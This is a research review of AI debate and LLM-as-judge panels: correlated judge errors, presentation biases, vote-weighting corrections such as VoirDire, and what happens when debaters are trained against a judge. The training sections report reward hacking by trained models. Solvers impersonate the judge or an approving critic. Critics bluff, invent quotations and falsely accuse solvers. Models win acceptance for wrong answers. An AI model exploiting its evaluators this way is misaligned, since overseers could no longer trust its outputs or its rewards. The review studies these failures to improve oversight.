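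A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of benchmarks, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, and that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

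These correlations cover all errors, not just those caused by presentation, so they may partly reflect hard questions or shared gaps in knowledge. A low correlation doesn't prove that a panel is safe either. If every debate in a test had polish on the wrong side, the three judges in the example would make uncorrelated errors. They would count as three independent judges under the formula, but their majority would be right only 35% of the time.

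### What diversity has to change

As before, let $q$ be the quality of an argument and let $c$ be 1 if it uses a cue and 0 if it doesn't. If judge $j$ gives the cue a weight of $w_j$ and makes a random error $e_j$, the panel's average score is

$$\bar x=q+\bar w c+\bar e$$

Adding judges shrinks the average random error $\bar e$ but does not remove the average weight $\bar w$ that judges give a cue. To cancel the cue's effect, a panel needs some judges who reward it and others who penalise it. Judges who ignore the cue only reduce its effect.

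Some biases do differ between model families. When many evaluations relied on one large judge such as GPT-4, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. It also showed less intra-model bias, a judge's tendency to favour its own kind of output. This bias favours different outputs in each family, so mixing families weakens it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff likewise found that averaging judges based on different models reduced bias in tests of sentiment and toxicity, and reduced it further when the judges' prompts and rating scales also varied. Using more than three judges added little.

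The same panel of models can cancel out its members' biases on one cue but not on another. In Soumik's tests of padding, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o slightly preferred shorter answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred longer ones. Their average preference was almost neutral, at +0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. But all three preferred markdown to plain prose, by an average of 0.50. Newer models can also share a bias. In Lukassen and colleagues' audit, the five that penalised padding came from four developers.

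Argument order is an example from actual AI debates. Carro and colleagues presented each debate twice, once with the correct side's argument first and once with it second. Three small open models from different developers all favoured whichever argument came first. When prompted to start from a correct general belief about the topic, the models performed as follows.

| Judge | Correct argument first | Correct argument second |
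|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.8% | 29.3% |
| Majority vote, if errors are otherwise independent | 97.5% | 45.8% |

The last row is a calculation, since the researchers didn't combine these judges. The vote would increase the effect of order from 43 points for the average judge to 52. A developer could cancel this bias by showing each order to half of the panel. A confident tone is harder to balance, because reversing it would require rewriting the transcript.

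### People judging AI debates

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of people and models on AI debates, collecting 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. They studied prior beliefs instead of presentation, so their results bear on presentation only indirectly. All the debaters were instances of Claude Opus 4.5, writing up to 100 words in each of three turns, and the researchers didn't vary the tone, length or formatting of the arguments.

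One debate concerned the Joint European Torus, an experimental fusion reactor. The true statement was that it had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained a fusion reaction. Someone who thinks nobody has achieved controlled fusion on Earth will lean towards the false statement. The researchers asked participants about such general beliefs in advance, and kept roughly as many people who started with a true belief as with a false one.

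Among 92 people who judged alone, 38 (41.3%) chose the right statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did afterwards. The debate changed the minds of 19 of the 54 who started out wrong, but only 4 of the 38 who started out right. If people had just switched answers at random, those two rates would have been similar, so the judges did learn something from the arguments. Their final accuracy was still modest, since random guessing would produce at least 53 right answers out of 92 about 9% of the time. People's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, with no gain in accuracy.

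The researchers afterwards grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three, and worked out each human panel's majority from the answers its members had given before any discussion. The majority was right in 31 panels (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence added only two panels to each figure, for 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%). The gain from before to after the debate was statistically significant with or without weighting.

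Most of the rise came from the debate rather than the voting. About 59% of the individuals in the three conditions that supplied these groups were right after the debate. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, which is almost what the groups achieved. When most members of a group had started with a false belief, the confidence-weighted vote rose from 19% to 44% correct, so it was still wrong more often than right.

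Discussion after the debate did not reliably improve accuracy. In another condition, 127 people talked in online rooms for 3 to 10 minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When 105 people each talked with two language models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant.

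### Model panels with planted beliefs

Language models could already answer many of the questions, so Carro and colleagues used the prompt to give each judge a true or false general belief. Judges with the true belief were the majority in half of the panels and the minority in the rest. In the identical panels, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse panels drew on five models from three companies, and each judge had an invented demographic profile.

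| Panel and procedure | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 identical, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| 7 identical, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| 3 identical, confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| 7 identical, confidence-weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| 3 identical, discussion with forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 identical, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
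| 7 identical, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 diverse, free discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 diverse, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The rows for votes and forced consensus give the accuracy of group decisions, and the rows for free discussion give the accuracy of individual judges.

No voting rule produced a significant gain. Overall accuracy was near 50%, but it depended heavily on which belief most of the panel held. After the debate, a majority vote of three judges was right 95.5% of the time when most held the true belief and 12.1% when most held the false one. With seven judges, the figures were 91.9% and 20.7%. A presentation cue that most judges favour could have a similar effect, although a belief planted in a prompt probably influences judges more than a liking for headings does.

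Confidence was also a poor guide to which model to trust. Judges with the false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Among people, by contrast, raising the required confidence to 75 out of 100 increased accuracy from 61% to 74%. Debaters might also find errors that judges from several companies make with confidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory study of 46 difficult questions, four models from two companies all got the same six wrong, and models from both companies were often confident in the wrong answers they shared.

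Forcing the judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. During discussion, 24 panels went from right to wrong and 5 went from wrong to right. About 16 panels never agreed, and the researchers counted these as wrong, so some of the apparent harm may be due to deadlock instead of persuasion.

Free discussion significantly raised accuracy in the diverse seven-judge panels, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Accuracy fell slightly in the identical panels, but the drop was not significant. In the diverse panels, 27.8% of outvoted judges who were wrong switched to the right answer, while only 11.1% of those who were right switched away from it. In the identical panels, outvoted judges who were right gave in to the majority more often (16.5%) than those who were wrong (8.6%).

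Diversity may not be the reason for the difference. About half of the six-point gain only made up for accuracy the diverse panels had lost during the debate. Their members were also stronger. With no planted belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time after a debate, and the other four models were right 85% to 96% of the time. The demographic profiles could have mattered too, and planting false beliefs worked least well in the diverse panels. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting with diverse panels, so their results don't show whether discussion is better than counting the same judges' votes.

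### Discussion when one answer is padded

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested the effect of presentation more directly by lengthening one of two answers and checking whether the verdict changed. In their version of discussion, a judge gives a verdict, a critic whose prompt encourages it to disagree responds with its own assessment, and the judge then keeps or revises the verdict.

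Without discussion, a judge based on DeepSeek's R1 kept 73.6% of its verdicts on MT-Bench after the researchers padded an answer. After one round of discussion with another copy of itself, it kept 65.4%, and two more rounds made little difference. Across all nine pairings of judge and critic, the first round lowered the share of verdicts kept by 3.5 to 13 percentage points. Discussion led to similar drops when the researchers instead reversed the order of the answers or added a claim that most people preferred one of them.

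Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias, but their measure doesn't subtract the changes that would have occurred without the padding. A critic that tends to disagree can overturn close verdicts at random, which would make every test look worse. The drop is therefore good evidence that discussion made verdicts less stable, but weaker evidence that it increased judges' preference for long answers. Length may also affect current judges less. In Lukassen and colleagues' audit, padding the worse answer changed 16 in 100 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond chance, but at most 3 in 100 of the recent language models' verdicts.

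Results were better when several models judged independently and a meta-judge either chose the best judgment or wrote its own after reading them all. This arrangement was about as stable as a single judge, usually within two percentage points. Larger pools were sometimes more stable than one judge when the order of answers changed.

The researchers also added a model whose design prevented the order of answers from affecting it. It made the judge more consistent over successive rounds when it served as a critic, but it had little effect when added to the meta-judge's pool, because the meta-judge showed no preference for its judgments. A panel may therefore not benefit from including an unbiased judge.

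### Changing how the votes count

A developer can also change how a panel combines its judges' opinions, though this works more easily against a few faulty judges than against a fault the judges share. *RoPoLL* (2026) shows that, under simple averaging, failing judges can in theory distort a panel's score without limit. A median would resist one judge that gives absurd scores, but if most judges add two points for polish, the median will be inflated too.

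Another option is to let a minority of judges veto an answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tried this because the judges it studied accepted too many wrong answers, and ordinary voting didn't correct their shared leniency. A veto can make a panel much stricter without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose three independent judges each accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. By majority vote, the panel accepts 90% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones. If any one judge can veto, it accepts 51% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones, but it distinguishes between them slightly less well, with a $d'$ of 1.55 compared with 1.64. *Beyond Consensus* found that the judges' leniency still limited vetoes, and proposed estimating each judge's bias from examples with known answers.

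In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate quality from judges' shared biases without using correct answers. They attribute patterns in many judges' scores to hidden causes, one of which is quality and the others shared biases. The method relies on assumptions about the structure of the scores to tell these causes apart.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, show why some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose the panel's scores for an answer form a list

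$$x=uq+vc$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $c$ is its polish, and $u$ and $v$ hold each judge's sensitivity to them. If quality and polish vary in the same way, swapping the names "quality" and "polish" leaves every score unchanged. No amount of agreement between the judges can then reveal which of the two they are responding to.

### A panel corrected by rewriting the answers

VoirDire avoids this problem with counterfactual perturbations. A program or language model rewrites some answers to change their formatting, length or other aspects of presentation, and the same judges score both versions. Since the rewrites are meant to leave quality unchanged, any consistent change in the scores comes from presentation. If headings raise judge A's scores by 2 points and don't affect judge B's, a simple average rises by 1 point, but giving A a quarter of the weight and B three quarters reduces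 the rise to half a point.

The full method records the changes in all the judges' scores as a list $\Delta$ for each rewritten answer, and averages the products $\Delta\Delta^{\top}$ into a matrix $G$. It first reduces the parts of the scores that respond most to the rewrites. It then chooses the judges' weights $w$ to make this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(w^{\top}\tilde x)}{w^{\top}Gw+\kappa\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

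Here $\tilde x$ is the list of adjusted scores and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The numerator rewards a panel for distinguishing between answers, and the denominator penalises it if its scores change with presentation. Because the method squares the changes, it penalises marking polish down as much as marking it up. This avoids the one-sided incentive in much of the fine-tuning research.

Shin and Sala tested the method directly on answers that GPT-4 had rewritten with rich formatting or added references. The table shows how much the panel's score moved up or down, on average, on a scale from 1 to 10.

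| Method of combining scores | Rich formatting | Added references |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.919 | 0.824 |
| Simple average | 0.506 | 0.325 |
| CARE | 0.418 | 0.286 |
| VoirDire | 0.304 | 0.234 |

VoirDire reduced the effect of formatting by 40% and the effect of references by 28% compared with simple averaging, but eliminated neither. Some of the remaining effect may be justified, since the rewrites could also rephrase or expand the answers. The comparison doesn't include a judge working alone, so it shows that the method of combining scores matters, but not that a panel beats its best member.

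VoirDire also improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. It was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% for majority voting and 60.5% for the best earlier method. It beat the earlier methods on 11 of 12 datasets, though some of these measured only agreement with human preferences. The judges were small open models that rated finished answers instead of debates.

The correction partly carried over to new cues. When Shin and Sala calibrated the panel using numbered layouts, boxed panels or decorative icons, the correction kept 72% to 81% of its benefit on the original formatting test and at least 91% on added references. This suggests that these judges respond to formatting and references in overlapping ways. Calibrating on references kept less of the benefit on formatting, 60% to 75%. Shin and Sala didn't run the same test on a confident tone, which a debater can adopt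 without adding visible decoration.

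## What happens when debaters are trained against a corrected judge

Most of the experiments so far tested a judge on arguments that were not written for that judge. In debate training, the judge's verdicts determine the debaters' reward, so correcting the judge also changes what the debaters learn to write. A warning might halve the effect of citations on the judge in existing transcripts and still leave trained debaters just as misleading, because they have learned another way to win.

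### From one cue to the next

Training can exploit a judge's weaknesses even if nobody has identified them. A debater writes several arguments on the same question, the judge scores them, and training makes the debater more likely to write arguments like the higher-scoring ones. Any habit that helps the debater win slightly more often will become more common, whether or not it has anything to do with the truth.

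Suppose 1% of a debater's arguments cite sources for show, and these win 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each round of training reproduces arguments in proportion to how often they win, the share $p$ that use the habit grows like this:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\frac{0.60}{0.50}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

About half of the arguments will have showy citations after 25 rounds, and about 99% after 50. Suppose a bias-aware instruction cuts the success rate of showy citations to 52%. An auditor might dismiss an advantage of two percentage points, but showy citations will still spread to half of the arguments, in about 117 rounds instead of 25.

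If the instruction completely removes the advantage of showy citations, training stops making them more common, but bold type or an emphatic tone may still help debaters win. If the judge overcorrects, so that arguments with citations win only 40% of the time, debaters learn to leave citations out, including genuine ones. Likewise, a judge that penalizes confidence rewards hesitation, and debaters can fake hesitation with phrases like "I may be wrong, but" as easily as they can fake confidence.

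Human judges could reward such habits too. Liu and colleagues collected verdicts that people had explained in writing. In 196 of these, one side of the debate had used a biased argument, and people favoured that side 62% of the time.

Tricks that work on a judge may also be easier to learn than the subject under debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on a fifth of their mathematics problems. The gap between performance on practised and new problems widened a lot when the reward came from correct answers, but only a little when it came from a judge. The researchers suggest that a judge makes much the same exploitable mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

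### Correcting reward models for length

Attempts to stop reward models from favouring long answers can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models chose correct answers over incorrect ones as often when the correct answers were short as when they were long. All of the models were biased by length, but the size and direction of the bias varied. An older model favoured long answers. Efforts to remove that preference can produce the opposite bias, in which the model prefers a concise wrong answer to a correct one, and a debater trained on such a reward would learn to be brief.

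Debaters trained against a judge corrected for length could also turn to many other features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several that reward models may favour, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) names the general problem, which is that correcting one bias at a time redirects the pressure of training towards others. Tests on finished answers can identify features that a judge might reward, but only training shows which ones a debater will adopt.

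### A judge told to ignore persuasive language

The Google DeepMind experiments come close to a direct test, because the judge's prompt already included a short instruction to be objective and ignore persuasive language. In the baseline setup of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote solutions to competition-style math problems. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether each final answer was correct and was not trained during the experiment.

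In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who replied to the solution before the verdict. The judge's prompt included an added instruction to examine the critique carefully, because the critic had been told to find flaws even in correct solutions. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

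The baseline solver still learned to persuade despite the instruction. It adopted authoritative language, declared some problems flawed, and inserted passages impersonating the judge or an approving critic. The real judge accepted one wrong solution that included an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who called the logic clean. Less than a third of the way through training, the rate of impersonation had reached about 90%, and by 60% of the way it was almost 100%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

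The table gives the highest accuracy that the solver reached on new problems under each kind of reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and a perfect one. The researchers give more weight to the fact that, after peaking, accuracy fell in the baseline runs but held steady in the debate runs. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there. There were three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis treats several solutions to the same problem as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the results.

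The experiment shows that a solver can learn fairly crude persuasion against a judge told to ignore persuasive language. Every version of the judge's prompt included this instruction, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

The team also tried having the judge choose between two solutions, which cancels out general scepticism. In a preliminary experiment, however, the solver learned to exploit the pairwise judge faster than it did the judge of single solutions. The researchers think the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness, and a pairwise choice doesn't cancel out that kind of preference.

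### When the critic exploits the judge

Adding a critic protected the judge from the solver but gave the critic an incentive to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, the critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. According to the team's post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy then collapsed. To prevent this, the researchers capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critics that exceeded the cap.

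Even with their length capped, the critics still used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject the solution for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Training may have pushed them toward emphasis once length was limited, or they may have used both from the start. The team had to restrict the critics because instructing the judge was not enough. The researchers worry that a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

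Weakening the judge made the bluffing worse. The researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, its accuracy nearly returned to the level it had reached in ordinary debates with the stronger judge, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

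Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic in a similar game. According to Carro and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a weaker model judge raised mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The critic won by making spurious objections. Both debaters were based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that could already solve most of the problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words.

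A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's bluster reduces these rates to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but it still accepts them at a rate 20 percentage points higher than wrong ones, so the solver should keep improving, though more slowly.

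The Google DeepMind team discards the critique after training and deploys only the solver's first answer. It accepts that the critic may lie, and compares it to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Accepting this is reasonable as long as the solver keeps improving, but on questions without an answer key, developers would struggle to notice that it had stopped. The team's reasoning also doesn't help a person who reads the debate to find out which answer is true.

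### Mistakes that don't depend on style

A judge that ignored every presentation cue could still reward convincing mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a small Qwen3 model using its own verdicts on its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by limiting the model's reasoning.

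The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so length can't explain their success. They were neatly structured but contained arithmetic mistakes. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed the same inflated acceptance, but the answers became longer.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example of a judging error that telling the judge to ignore style can't fix. In a problem where Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, a model trained against a judge almost five times its size set out each step correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the answer.

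Wang trained two small models against various frozen judges, in 12 pairings. No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, regardless of the judge's assessment. The table shows two judges of different sizes from the same family, each used to train the smaller of the two models.

| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
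|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less. The correlation across the 12 pairings was −0.69, with a wide margin of error (−0.94 to −0.14). This suggests that better discrimination offers some protection, but even the 7B judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller model didn't clearly improve even with that reward, so the judge isn't necessarily the cause of its failure to improve.

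Zhou found that making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's worked much better than a warning. The judge accepted 89% of the trained model's wrong answers under the usual prompt, 72% when told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, and about 1% when it had to write down its own answer first. Zhou then used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. After this training, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers.

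Having the judge commit to an answer first kept working when debaters were trained against it because the judge could solve 93% of the problems alone. On a set of programming tasks, the same method made the weakest judge less reliable because most of its own solutions were wrong. Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't solve, so the method could apply only to disputed steps small enough for the judge to work out.

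Panels offered less protection. Zhou trained the model against judges from three families and rewarded it only when all three approved. The share of its wrong answers that all three judges approved rose from 41% to 73%. A judge that wasn't used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers, with the share rising from 56% to 85%.

### How much the opponent helps

Zhou's and Wang's models faced no critic. A critic might have pointed out that 5, 8 and 28 add up to 41. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any debaters, but they measured how much a critic improves the verdicts that developers would use as rewards. In three of the five model pairings, debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. In the other two, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither was statistically significant.

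The critics in the successful pairings were better than the judges at recognising wrong solutions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also report, in an expanded account titled *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that the judge must be above some threshold of ability. With only a handful of pairings, these conditions are hard to separate from the models' general ability.

In Elasky and colleagues' tests, a single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further replies made no measurable difference. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a reply helped the weakened judge, perhaps because training had taught the critic to bluff. Tests with untrained debaters could therefore lead developers to drop replies, a safeguard they will need later.

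Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection, a substitute for training that takes less computation. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side used the sample the judge favoured most out of several. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone made them win more often but reduced their accuracy, and adding a critic reversed that loss of accuracy.

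Arcadia Alignment found that selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference, which seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's results. In Google DeepMind's preliminary experiments, debates with a frozen critic did no better than training without one, and the team concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. But best-of-N can only choose among responses the original model would already give, and Arcadia Alignment's main tests used only 28 problems. Sustained training can develop habits that are very rare at the start, so a fixed critic may look adequate until the solver learns to get past it.

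Two older studies give some reason for optimism. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters and found that selecting arguments to win more often also made the judges more accurate. Their strict word limits and quotation checks prevented some of the easier ways to cheat. Arnesen and colleagues found that debate training also made a fine-tuned judge more accurate, though the fine-tuning hadn't targeted style.

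### What honest debaters lose

Penalties for suspicious features can also fall on debaters who use them honestly. The Google DeepMind judge's prompt allowed a solver to rely on standard undergraduate mathematics without proof, but required the judge to mark a solution incorrect if it cited an advanced theorem or paper without proving the result in full. The rule was reasonable, because the solver might invent a theorem and the judge had no way to look it up.

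But a solver who reached the right answer with a real theorem would also lose. In mathematics, it could avoid this by writing out the proof, if it had the space. A debater who cites a historical document or a medical trial can't do the same, because reasoning alone can't show a judge that the document or trial exists. The prompt also let the judge decide which results counted as standard, so a dishonest solver could present an obscure or imaginary result as common knowledge.

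Training can remove honest uncertainty just as easily. Suppose a debater is right about 95% of the claims it states flatly and 70% of the claims it hedges, and makes equal numbers of each. A judge who knows this can concentrate on checking the hedged claims. If the judge marks hedging down, the debater learns to state everything flatly, and if the judge has overcorrected and favours hedging, the debater learns to hedge everything. Either way, all its claims are now worded with the same confidence and 82.5% of them are right, so the judge can no longer use the wording to decide what to check. Letting an opponent challenge overstated confidence, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018, might preserve some honest hedges, provided the judge can tell when the challenge is fair.

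In the Google DeepMind debates, the critic's usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But a critic earned nothing if it conceded and all eight votes were that the solution was right, and by late training critics rarely conceded. Training produced the same nitpicking when the prompt instead told the critic never to suggest that a solution was correct.

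No correction to the judge would have solved this, because the reward penalized concessions. The researchers also tried using the answer key to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the true verdict. The critic improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because the judge tended not to change them.

### Retraining the judge as the debaters change

When debaters adapt to a corrected judge, the obvious response is to keep correcting it. Developers would collect debates from the latest debaters, find out which side was right in each, retrain the judge on these examples, and resume training the debaters. If debaters have begun to fake hesitation, the new examples will include dishonest debaters who hesitate, and the judge can learn that hesitation is no longer a sign of honesty.

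Prover-verifier games are an early version of this idea. Elasky and colleagues report that Kirchner and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model, the prover, to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate, with the aim of making the reasoning easier to follow. Elasky and colleagues point out that these games optimise for readable reasoning instead of true conclusions, and that they have no second debater. The games therefore don't show whether a judge could keep up with two debaters who are both learning to exploit it.

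The Google DeepMind researchers kept their judge frozen, but in a side experiment they used correct answers to train the critic model to judge solutions from a fixed solver. It learned to classify them reasonably well, so a judge can learn to assess a particular solver if it has true labels. Because the solver was not learning at the same time, the experiment doesn't show how long that skill would last. The researchers expect debate to scale better than continual updates to a reward model, because the critic improves along with the solver.

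Retraining the judge requires correct answers, which developers often won't have. They could use questions with known answers, but debaters might behave differently on questions whose answers nobody can check. If developers used the existing judge's verdicts as labels instead, the new judge would learn the old one's mistakes.

The judge and debaters may also cycle through the same behaviors. Suppose the judge learns to ignore bold type, so the debaters stop using it. The next training debates then contain almost no bold type, and after several updates the judge may lose its resistance to it. Bold type would then help debaters win again. Keeping older debates in the training set would help prevent this.

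Designing the rewards carefully may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on long reading tasks. They matched the rewards closely to the theory's assumptions but still present the results as a case of misaligned incentives.

To test a corrected judge directly, researchers would train two copies of the same debaters, one against the original judge and the other against the corrected judge, for the same amount of time and on questions with known answers. They would then compare how accurate each judge is on the debates its own debaters now produce, and run a new crossed test that includes cues nobody had listed at the start. If they retrain the judge along the way, they would need to repeat both measurements after each update, on old debates as well as new ones.
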